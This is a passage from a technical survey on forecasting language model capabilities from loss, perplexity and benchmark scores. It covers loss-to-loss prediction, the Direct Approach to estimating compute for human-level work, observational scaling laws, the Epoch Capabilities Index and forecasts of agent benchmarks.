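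The method also generally predicted the ranking of models left out of the calculation. Many of the largest errors were for models trained on unusual data, such as code, multilingual text or the output of GPT-4. When used to choose training text, the method worked well on unfiltered data but gave no benefit on the filtered collection.

*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) selects about 30 tokens, passages or documents per benchmark whose perplexity best tracks the scores of 32 models. With so few models and so many candidates, some of the correlations could be due to chance, so the selected text needs to be tested on models not used to select it.

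### Predicting one loss from another

A developer may want to know how far progress on one kind of text will carry over to another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets, some consisting mostly of English and one entirely of code. For models trained on one dataset (the source), loss on another kind of text (the target) followed the formula

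L_target = K × (L_source − E_source)^κ + E_target

- E_source is the irreducible loss on the source.
- E_target is the loss on the target that would remain even with unlimited parameters and unlimited text from the source.
- K and κ are fitted constants. K sets the size of the effect and κ the shape of the curve.

If κ is above 1, equal reductions in source loss lower the target loss by less and less. For example, with K = 1 and κ = 2, reducing the source loss by 0.1 nats lowers the target loss by 0.07 nats when the source loss starts 0.4 above its minimum, but by only 0.01 when it starts 0.1 above. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found such diminishing returns when models trained on English with little or no code had to predict code. For benchmark questions, κ was often below 1, so equal reductions in source loss lowered the target loss by more and more. They suggest that such questions resemble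 rare parts of the training text, which models learn late.

The formula is useful when a developer changes datasets. In one test, the researchers had already trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on one dataset and wanted to predict the task loss of an equally large model trained on another. They had only eight small runs on the new data. The table compares the average errors of three methods:

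| Task | Loss-to-loss formula | Extrapolation from compute | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

The method has a modest advantage over extrapolating from compute. It requires estimating irreducible losses, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues think this estimation is the most likely cause of its failures. It also predicts the loss on correct answers, which forecasters still have to convert into a score.

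### When the training data differ

The constants in the formula depend mainly on the training data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 6,000 saved copies of models, changing one feature of the training at a time. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different design, made little difference, but changing the training data shifted the whole curve. This study is also the basis for the assumption that models trained on the same data do about equally well at equal loss.

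The results for three transformers with 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, illustrate the effect. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, C4 is general web text, and the Pile is a mixture of many sources:

| Training data | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on five benchmarks | HellaSwag loss | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
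| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 4.68 | 3.26 | 4.46 |

The first two models have equal loss on general text, but the FineWeb-Edu model is far better at predicting correct MMLU answers and slightly worse on HellaSwag. The Pile model has the lowest loss on general text but a higher benchmark loss than the FineWeb-Edu model. By contrast, a Mamba model trained on C4 has almost the same benchmark loss as the C4 transformer, 4.75.

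Models with equal average loss on general text can have different abilities, and the same can happen within a domain. For example, a model trained mainly on web development code and another trained mainly on scientific programs could have equal loss on a mixed sample of code but quite different abilities.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) wanted to know how much of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2025 came from better data and how much from better models. They trained small models using combinations of each year's public datasets and model designs. They decided against measuring this with loss because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever training data resembled that text. Instead, they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which was noisier, and repeated runs with different random seeds to compensate.

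At 10^19 FLOP, better data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, compared with 3.7-fold for better models. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for larger models. But if the pattern holds, better data is both the larger source of progress and the one that makes loss hardest to compare between years.

When the data stay fixed, held-out loss is still a more precise measure than benchmark results. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compares batch sizes (the number of examples a model processes before each weight update) for models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Mostly the same batch sizes did best on benchmarks and on held-out loss, but the benchmark results fluctuated much more.

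### Leaked text and misleading text

Data leakage can distort either the loss or the benchmark score. If a model has trained on the domain text, its loss is too low and it looks more capable than it is. If it has trained on the benchmark, its score is too high for its loss. Huang and colleagues checked for benchmark leakage by examining the 20 percent of tokens in each test question to which a model assigned the lowest probabilities. If even these probabilities are fairly high, the model has probably trained on the question. Alibaba's Qwen models stood out on this measure for two mathematics benchmarks, and their scores were generally above the line relating score to loss. Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics fit, so the published correlation for mathematics covers only the other models.

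New text solves the first problem only until developers train on it, so researchers have to keep replacing it. New repositories can also contain old code that programmers have copied, so Xuyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates. They also tried to exclude code written by language models, because it could favour models of the same family. Excluding it will get harder as models write more of the public code. Private code is harder for other developers to train on, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have used their own to measure loss.

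Benchmark scores can mislead even when no test questions have leaked into the training data, because some models may be more familiar with the type of question. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models ranked differently on two tests of mathematical word problems. The two rankings agreed much better after a short period of reinforcement learning to familiarize every model with each task. Differences in familiarity may therefore partly explain a weak correlation between loss and benchmark scores.

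Loss on text from one domain also depends on style, because most tokens in a document reflect vocabulary, grammar and layout. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a 13-billion-parameter model to calculate the perplexity of a few short generated texts. A repetitive text and one with very simple wording had the lowest perplexity, and a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. A model could similarly lower its loss on code by learning how programmers indent lines and name variables, without getting better at solving problems.

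Even text from the right domain can be about a skill but give the reader little occasion to use it. A history of cryptography, for example, can mention dozens of broken ciphers without requiring the reader to break one. In Sagawa and Kojima's chemistry experiments, the loss kept falling after the test scores had stopped improving, even on the molecules used in the tests. The model was getting better at filling in missing parts of a molecule's written formula, which evidently did not require knowing much more about the molecule's properties.

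### Low perplexity with a wrong answer

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that a model can have a very low loss on a sequence that it gets wrong. Their task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. The theorem applies to transformers with a common type of position encoding that always choose the likeliest next token. It also assumes that the model can copy some string correctly at every length, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. The proof has four steps:

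1. An earlier result shows that such a transformer responds smoothly to its input. If two long inputs differ in a small enough share of their tokens, the output probabilities are almost the same.
2. Take a long string that the model copies correctly and flip one bit. In a long enough string, one bit is a small enough share.
3. The model therefore gives almost the same output as before, which is the original string. This is now wrong by one bit.
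4. The penalty for that bit is limited, and averaging divides it by the length of the string. As the string gets longer, the loss on the altered string approaches the loss on the original, which is at most −ln(1 − γ).

For example, suppose the model gives each bit of the original string a probability of 0.999, which is a loss of 0.001 nats per bit. If it makes the same predictions on the altered string, the loss on the flipped bit is 6.9 nats. The average loss is then 0.0079 nats per bit for a string of 1,000 bits and 0.0017 for one of 10,000, although the model miscopies both.

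The theorem proves that such strings exist but not that they are common in ordinary text. Veličković and colleagues tested for the effect on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, using a string of zeros and the same string with a final 1. As the strings grew longer, the models became less likely to copy the final 1, and the losses on the two strings converged. Gemma's results were noisy but followed the same trend.

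Besides the problem of averaging, loss depends on confidence, so a more accurate model can have a higher loss. Suppose one model answers 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.70. Its average loss is 0.61 nats. Another model answers 80 percent correctly but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.95. Its average loss is 0.64 nats, because each mistake has a loss of about 3 nats. At that level of confidence, it would need an accuracy of 81 percent to match the first model's loss.

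In a further experiment, they trained a transformer to tell whether strings of up to 16 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Across copies saved during training, the correlation between log-perplexity and score was −0.94 on new strings of these lengths. On strings of 128 bits it was +0.31, so copies with lower perplexity tended to score worse. The most accurate copy on long strings had one of the highest perplexities. This is a small, artificial task that is unusually difficult for transformers. But a dangerous capability may also involve problems unlike those in the training text, and a strong correlation on familiar text would be weak evidence that perplexity predicts performance on those problems.

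### Equal loss, one solution

Two models can also tie on a domain's text because one is better at the routine parts and the other at the part that matters. Consider an invented file of 1,000 tokens in which a programmer has corrected a security flaw. Five tokens make up the correction, and the other 995 are ordinary code and comments:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each correction token | 0.90 | 0.01 |
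| Loss on each correction token (nats) | 0.105 | 4.605 |
| Average loss on the other 995 tokens | 0.803 | 0.781 |
| Average loss on the whole file | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Chance of writing the whole correction | 59% | 1 in 10 billion |

Model B makes up for its failure by predicting each routine token slightly better, by about 0.02 nats. If it improved by another 0.01 nats on each of those tokens, its loss on the file would be lower than Model A's, but it still could not write the correction. Converting to bits per character would not fix this problem if both models used the same tokenizer, nor would adding more files of the same kind.

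Measuring the loss on only the five correction tokens would distinguish the models. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) uses a related check on pairs of sentences that differ in a few pivotal tokens. A model should assign the correct sentence a higher probability, and most of the difference in perplexity should come from those tokens.

For software flaws, recent corrections could supply the pivotal tokens, because the difference between the old and new code marks them. But in Model A's case, the code before those tokens already leads to the place that needs correcting. A low loss on those tokens would show that the model can repair a flaw once it reaches the right line, but not that it can find the flaw in a large program.

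## From indistinguishable text to human-level performance

It is hard to judge how well a model can do science from its loss on scientific text alone, so researchers usually compare loss with test scores. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a way to interpret loss without any test, known as the Direct Approach. It assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If experts can't tell a model's papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as good as the scientists at writing them. A low enough loss makes the two kinds of text hard to tell apart, and a scaling law gives the compute needed to reach that loss.

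Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average amount of output that a judge must see to reliably recognize the model. Suppose a chess program has a k-performance of 250 moves when the judge is a grandmaster. Nearly all chess games end in fewer moves, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, or better.

### How many tokens an ideal judge needs

The link to loss is a standard identity:

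H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

- p is the probability that human writers choose a given next token, and q is the probability that the model gives it.
- H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, which is the model's loss.
- H(p) is the entropy of human text, which is the irreducible loss.
- KL(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over human text.

The reducible loss is therefore the divergence per token between real text and the model's predictions. An ideal judge, who knows p and q exactly, can use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1945:

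1. Start with even odds that the writer is human.
2. After each token, multiply the odds by p/q. If people would write a certain word 3 percent of the time and the model 2 percent, seeing that word multiplies the odds by 1.5.
3. Take logarithms, so that each token adds ln(p/q). Some tokens add a negative amount, but on human text the average addition is the reducible loss.
4. Stop when the odds reach 100 to 1 either way. Since ln(100) is about 4.6, this takes on average about 4.6/(L − E) tokens, where L is the loss and E the irreducible loss.

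The judge needs about 18 tokens at a reducible loss of 0.25 nats, roughly Chinchilla's, and 460 at 0.01 nats. The formula leaves out the small chance of stopping at the wrong verdict; including it would change 4.6 to about 4.5.

Wald's test assumes independent samples, but each token in a text depends on the ones before it. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat language as stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that its statistics don't drift and that one very long sample is representative of all text. They acknowledge that real language has neither property, but consider the approximation useful. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) applies the same test to two AI models to find how many tokens are needed to tell which is better.

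### From tokens to compute

If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, Hoffmann's formula gives a reducible loss of about 1,070/C^0.154, where C is compute in FLOP. The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted give about 2,710/C^0.178. The choice hardly matters for existing models, since an ideal judge would recognize Chinchilla's text after 18 tokens with the first set and 29 with the second. It matters much more for longer texts. Training a model whose text the judge would need 460 tokens to recognize takes about 6 × 10^32 FLOP with the original constants but 3 × 10^30 with the refitted ones, which is 200 times less.

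Even the refitted law may be unreliable so far from the data, since the larger of those two figures is about a billion times Chinchilla's compute. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) extrapolated four published sets of training runs to only 300 times the largest run in each. Curves that fitted the data as well as the standard fit differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss.

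The next step is to choose a length of text that would demonstrate human-level work. Barnett and Besiroglu chose the length of a scientific paper because automating science would probably transform the economy. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the method, puts the average paper at 5,600 tokens in its forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*.

Human judges also need more text than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a slowdown factor, s, which divides every change in the judge's log-odds and so multiplies the number of tokens needed. This is equivalent to assuming that a person notices only a fraction 1/s of the evidence. Nobody had measured s, so Epoch AI polled its own staff. The resulting distribution has a median of 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of 290. For a 5,600-token paper and odds of 100 to 1, these values imply:

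| Slowdown factor | Reducible loss needed (nats) | Compute, original constants (FLOP) | Compute, refitted constants (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 0.0008 | 7 × 10^39 | 4 × 10^36 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 2 × 10^33 | 9 × 10^30 |
| 53 | 0.044 | 4 × 10^28 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 290 | 0.24 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 |

A tenfold change in the slowdown changes the compute by a factor of 3.3 million with the original constants, or about 400,000 with the refitted ones. The bottom row can't be right, because it implies that Chinchilla, which used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, could already write whole papers that experts would take for human work.

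Barnett and Besiroglu combine ranges for the length and slowdown into a probability distribution over compute, then lower the probability of amounts that developers have already used without transforming the economy. They regard the required length of text as an even larger uncertainty than the scaling law. In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis experimented with Epoch AI's tools and found that plausible changes to the length and slowdown could move the median date for transformative AI a few decades later. Switching to the refitted constants moved it earlier.

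### Liu's estimate of the cost

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) used the same theory to estimate a cost. It treats peer review as a Turing test that an AI scientist has to pass, and assumes the judge decides once the odds reach 10 to 1.

Liu also estimated the slowdown from data, using an online game called "Human or Not?" in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players were right 60 to 70 percent of the time after reading roughly 30 to 50 tokens, so they gained about 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. By Hoffmann's formula, an ideal judge should gain 0.14 nats per token against GPT-4, which implies a slowdown factor of 5 to 14. This estimate is rough because the game used several different models and its players were not trained experts.

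With a slowdown of 10, GPT-4's text would pass as human for about 170 tokens, or 150 words. A 4,000-word paper is 27 times as long, and a model that could write one that passed would need about 2 billion times as much compute as GPT-4. Liu assumed that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, so the larger model would cost $2 × 10^16, or about 200 years of global GDP. Even if the world spent half its GDP on the model and the economy grew by 2 percent a year, paying for it would take 110 years.

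With the refitted constants and the slowdown kept at 10, the cost falls to less than one year of global GDP. But Liu's estimate of the slowdown also depends on the scaling law, and re-estimating it with the new constants raises the cost to about 11 years of global GDP. Liu argues that the first human-level AI will need better data, a better architecture or some other improvement, rather than being simply a larger GPT trained on lightly filtered text. Liu does not conclude that human-level AI is centuries away.

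### Text that looks right

Human-level work doesn't require human-like text. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of Go, which a program can play very well in a style no one would mistake for a person's. This is why they present their compute estimate as an upper bound. Imitating researchers should be enough to automate research, but developers may find a method that takes less compute.

Whether indistinguishable text is sufficient for human-level performance depends on the task. An ideal judge could check a mathematical proof from the text alone, because the proof contains the whole argument. But a report of a medical trial describes events outside the text, so a model could imitate such reports perfectly, including how often drugs turn out to work, without any information about whether the particular drug works. No judge could distinguish the model's report from a real one by reading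 it, yet the report would be worthless. The argument is therefore much stronger for mathematics than for experimental science, unless the model also has to run the experiments.

The slowdown factor also creates a problem, because the worse the judge, the less compute human-level performance appears to require. With a slowdown of 53, a model can diverge from human text by a total of about 245 nats over the length of a paper before the judge reaches odds of 100 to 1. That divergence could consist entirely of harmless differences in style, or of 53 decisive points at which a scientist would be certain of the next token and the model gives it a probability of only 1 percent. A proof with that many gaps would be useless. As in the earlier example of the security fix, we can't tell from the average which errors matter.

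Barnett and Besiroglu answer that the judge can be as strong as necessary, with special tools or unlimited time. Such a judge would catch the gaps, but would also have a slowdown closer to 1, which raises the compute estimate towards the top row of the table. The lower estimates therefore require a less attentive judge, who might miss the gaps.

*Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) also doubts that a constant slowdown describes people well. Judges who knew they updated too slowly could correct for it, and people probably also misread some evidence as favouring the wrong side. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to settle this, in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90 percent sure who wrote it. Liu objects that nobody can calculate the ideal judge's performance for comparison, because the true probabilities of human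 text are unknown. Asking people to tell two language models apart would avoid this problem.

The same review points out that a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally produce something that obviously isn't human. This matters because the reducible loss gives the judge's average progress only on human text. On the model's own text, the average is the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), which pretraining doesn't measure. Liu assumes that the two averages are about equal once the model is close to human.

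The number of tokens a judge needs can differ greatly depending on whether the judge reads human text or the model's text. Suppose a model matches human writers except that it puts 1 percent of its probability on tokens that no person would ever write. Its reducible loss is only 0.01 nats, and a judge reading human text would need about 460 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1 that a person wrote it. A judge reading the model's text would be certain that the model wrote it at the first such token, which comes after 100 tokens on average.

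### Errors that build up

A model writing a paper continues from its own output instead of human text, so an early mistake may lead to others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) discusses a well-known version of this worry from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. His argument multiplies the probabilities that each token is correct, as in exact-match scoring. At an error rate of 0.1 percent per token, only 0.4 percent of 5,600-token papers would be free of errors. Real errors are not independent, though, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites evidence that error rates can fall at some points in a text. A model that rereads its work can also correct mistakes.

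Theoretical results on this question depend on how researchers measure the distance between two distributions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) uses the Hellinger distance and shows that if a model can't represent the true distribution exactly, next-token training can produce text whose quality declines with length. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use the Kullback-Leibler divergence and find that the model's unavoidable error isn't amplified in this way. The divergence of a whole text is exactly the sum of the divergences at each token, where each token is predicted from the human text before it. For n tokens it is n × (L − E), the same quantity that the Direct Approach uses, so the method accounts for text length.

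The total divergence also limits how badly the model's own writing can go wrong. By a result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event, such as a fatal error in the paper, differs between human and model text by at most

√(n × (L − E) / 2)

To keep this difference below 10 percentage points, the total divergence must not exceed 0.02 nats. For a 5,600-token paper, the scaling laws imply that this requires about 10^55 FLOP with the original constants and 6 × 10^49 with the refitted ones. The threshold in the Direct Approach is a total of 4.6 nats for an ideal judge and 245 for a judge with a slowdown of 53. At both levels, the formula's upper limit on the difference is above 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing about the paper's quality. The model may still write well, but showing that would require evidence other than the divergence.

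### If the irreducible loss is wrong

All these calculations subtract an irreducible loss that nobody can observe. For existing models, a moderate error in this value changes the number of tokens the judge needs, but for much larger models it can invalidate the method. If the true entropy of text were 0.1 nats per token below the fitted value of E, models that follow the scaling law would approach a loss 0.1 nats too high. With any amount of compute, an ideal judge would then need only about 46 tokens to recognize the model, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 2,400, less than half a paper, so the upper bound on compute would not exist for that recipe.

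An error of 0.1 nats is quite possible, since the two formulas that Ajroldi and colleagues fitted to the same runs gave irreducible losses 0.39 nats apart. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) looked for the limit differently, by measuring how well four models predicted text as they were given more preceding context. On web text, the loss per character was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, while on poetry it seemed to reach a plateau. The web results are compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero, but don't establish it.

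Barnett and Besiroglu accept that the form of the scaling law and its constants are uncertain, and that Hoffmann's law describes one kind of model trained on one dataset. A law fitted to scientific text, using models with much longer contexts, would be a better basis for the calculation, though its value for the irreducible loss would still be an extrapolation.

### The proofs of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

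These are research results at the highest level, and no developer had spent anything close to 200 years of global GDP on training. The proofs also didn't need to resemble human writing. Proof-checking software can verify an argument even if a mathematician could tell that a machine wrote it. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's mathematics without making its text more human-like, and the Direct Approach does not count such gains.

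All of this is consistent with the upper bound, which allows an ability to appear with any smaller amount of compute. It also supports Liu's view that developers would find something better than just enlarging GPT, and it shows how misleading the cost figure would have been as a forecast. To refute the bound, someone would have to train a model with the stated compute and find that it still couldn't do the work, which isn't feasible at 10^33 FLOP or more. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested testing the method on games such as chess and Go instead, by comparing its bounds with the compute that programs needed to master them.

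Turning the bound into a forecast requires an estimate of how far it lies above the true requirement, and the theory doesn't provide one. Epoch AI chose an adjustment by judgment for its interactive model, moving the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, the scale of the largest training run at the time, and leaving five sevenths of the original distance. The scaling presumably applies to orders of magnitude, so a bound of 10^32 FLOP would become an estimate of 10^30. The model gave a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029, but these results depend on the adjustment as well as on assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms.

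The Direct Approach gives only an upper bound, an amount of compute by which imitation should have produced an ability. This is the wrong kind of limit for a safety warning, because a developer needs to know how much compute can be used before a dangerous ability might appear.

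## Observational scaling laws

Outsiders usually can't measure a frontier model's loss and often don't know how much compute its developer used, but test scores are public for hundreds of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, forecast some test scores from others, without training any models or using loss. They call their formulas observational scaling laws because the formulas predict complex abilities from simple observable quantities, such as scores on standard benchmarks.

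Compute alone predicts capabilities poorly across developers, because some training recipes produce much more capable models from the same amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues assume that all models draw on the same few underlying capabilities. Under this assumption, model families (models of different sizes built with one recipe) differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

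### From benchmark scores to capability components

The method has four steps:

1. **Collect scores.** Ruan and colleagues used 77 base models from 21 families, or about 100 models including post-trained ones. Eight benchmarks covered knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.
2. **Extract components.** Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most, then further sums that capture what is left.
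3. **Relate the components to compute.** Within each family, the first component rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9).
4. **Map the components to a new task.** A sigmoid converts them into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β1 × S1 + β2 × S2 + β3 × S3 + α)))

S1, S2 and S3 are a model's first three components, and the other constants come from fitting the curve to models already evaluated on the new test. The first component explains about 80 percent of the variation in scores and resembles a general average. The second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third emphasizes programming. The three together explain about 97 percent of the variation.

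Here is a small example with invented scores, in percent:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Mathematics | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Programming | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Component | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^22 | 10^23 | undisclosed |
| Score on the new task | 2 | 10 | forecast: 38 |

The three scores rise together, so one component captures all the differences between the models. Its weights are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which gives Model A a component value of 2/3 × 30 + 2/3 × 20 + 1/3 × 20 = 40. Models A and B belong to one family, in which ten times the compute raised this value by 30. Model C comes from another developer, but the first family would reach its value with about 10^24 FLOP. Ruan and colleagues use the same method to convert each of their models' values into the compute that Meta's Llama 2 family would need to reach it.

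On a sigmoid, every 30-point increase in the component multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Between A and B that factor is about 5.4, so the forecast for C is 38 percent. This forecast is very sensitive to Model A's score. If the new task has 100 questions, Model A answered two correctly. If it had answered only one correctly, the forecast for C would be 55 percent, and if it had answered three, 29 percent. If A and B had both scored zero, their scores could not be used to fit a curve.

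### Held-out tests

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used to train Llama-2-7B, and forecast the scores of the other 30. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its original value because too many models below the original limit already had almost perfect scores.

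The forecasts were much more accurate than ones based on compute or model size, often even when the models in the fit scored only slightly above chance. The published formulas imply the following curves:

| Task | Llama 2 compute for a score of 50% (FLOP) | Increase in compute from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 4 × 10^22 | 6-fold |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1 × 10^23 | 95-fold |
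| Unscrambling words | 1 × 10^24 | 160-fold |
| Questions in Persian | 4 × 10^24 | 80-fold |

Although all four curves are smooth, a capability can still improve sharply without warning from one model to the next. On the subtraction task, using ten times as much compute for the next model could raise the score from 10 to 96 percent.

Ruan and colleagues published these formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts matched the newer models' results well on the emergent tasks but were somewhat off on mathematical word problems answered without written reasoning. In a separate test on transliterating words into phonetic symbols, the method predicted that performance would rise but not exactly how, possibly because the benchmarks used to derive the components barely cover that skill.

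For agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in sequence, Ruan and colleagues held out the best tenth of the models on two collections of tests, AgentBench and AgentBoard. The forecasts were accurate even though the held-out models, which included GPT-4, scored more than 10 points above any in the fit. But a tenth was only a few models, and when they held out a fifth on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low. Programming ability had a large weight in the formulas for both collections.

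The method can also forecast how much a prompting technique will help larger models. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. On GSM8K, the formulas imply that chain-of-thought prompting raises the score from 6 to 17 percent at Llama-2-7B's compute and from 17 to 61 percent at Llama-2-70B's. Having the model answer five times and taking the most common answer adds only about 1 point for the smaller model and 5 for the larger. The larger models' results followed these forecasts closely, although the fit used only weak models.

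### Forecasting a model before it exists

Ruan and colleagues' method needs a model's scores on the basic benchmarks, so somebody must already have trained it. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, removed this requirement by predicting the underlying skills from a planned model's size and training text:

skill = a + b × ln N + c × ln D + d × ln N × ln D

*N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The constants *b*, *c* and *d* are the same for all families, while *a* measures how efficient each family is at that skill. One small model is therefore enough to estimate *a* for a new family, and the formula can then forecast the skill of the family's larger models.

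They tested this on 12 benchmarks and 30 model families. For each family being forecast, the method used only that family's smallest model. Its average errors were often lower than those of formulas based on total compute. It also predicted the coding score of Llama 3 70B reasonably well from smaller models and other families.

In the three-skill version, the skills resembled reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, and knowledge on both size and training text. These names are the researchers' interpretation, and the instruction-following skill was no longer recognizable when they fitted four skills. The formula also assumes that a model family's efficiency stays constant as its models grow, so its predictions will be wrong if the developer changes the training recipe for the largest model.

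### One index for many benchmarks

Benchmarks last only a short time. According to Epoch AI, they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index connects older and newer benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which resembles the way examiners compare students who took different exams:

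score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the steepness of the curve. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a steepness of 3, GPT-5 would score 50 percent and GPT-4 about 4 percent.

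The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 a year. In the Llama families, ten times the training compute appears to add about 0.39. Ho and colleagues also estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, though their results range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Any conversion from compute to capability therefore goes out of date quickly, though how quickly is uncertain.

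The index reproduces individual scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81 percent of the variation in scores on average. But it overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On a test of identifying where photographs were taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Estimates for the hardest new benchmarks are uncertain because hardly any models do well on them yet.

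Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. These correlations are high enough to justify a general index, but even at 0.73, one ranking leaves nearly half of the variation in the other unexplained. A developer that trains specifically for one ability can raise it well above the level expected from the index.

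### Forecasts for agents in 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of forecasting the best score that any model will reach. They started from training compute or from the release date, and either predicted the score directly or first predicted a general measure of capability. One such measure was Ruan and colleagues' first component. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They tested each route on later models, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points:

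| Route | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate forecasts came from the release date, which reflects better methods as well as more compute. But a date says nothing about a particular training run, and some of the test periods covered only two months. Pimpale and colleagues then used the route from date to Elo rating, because both are public for most frontier models, to forecast three agent benchmarks:

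| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agent, January 2026 | Strong performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.73 | – | 1.0, the expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two benchmarks assume the best agents, and the ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals. The interval for RE-Bench covers almost eight years, which is too wide to plan around.

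Such forecasts are hard to judge because a score depends on the software around the model as well as on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pimpale and colleagues' simple agent solved about 33 percent of the SWE-bench problems, while the best public agent solved 62.2 percent. A score of 70 percent in January 2026 could therefore have meant that progress was faster than forecast for simple agents or slower than forecast for highly optimized ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues more broadly that a forecast date is meaningful only if the target is well defined, the scores are comparable, and the stated uncertainty allows for changes in measurement.

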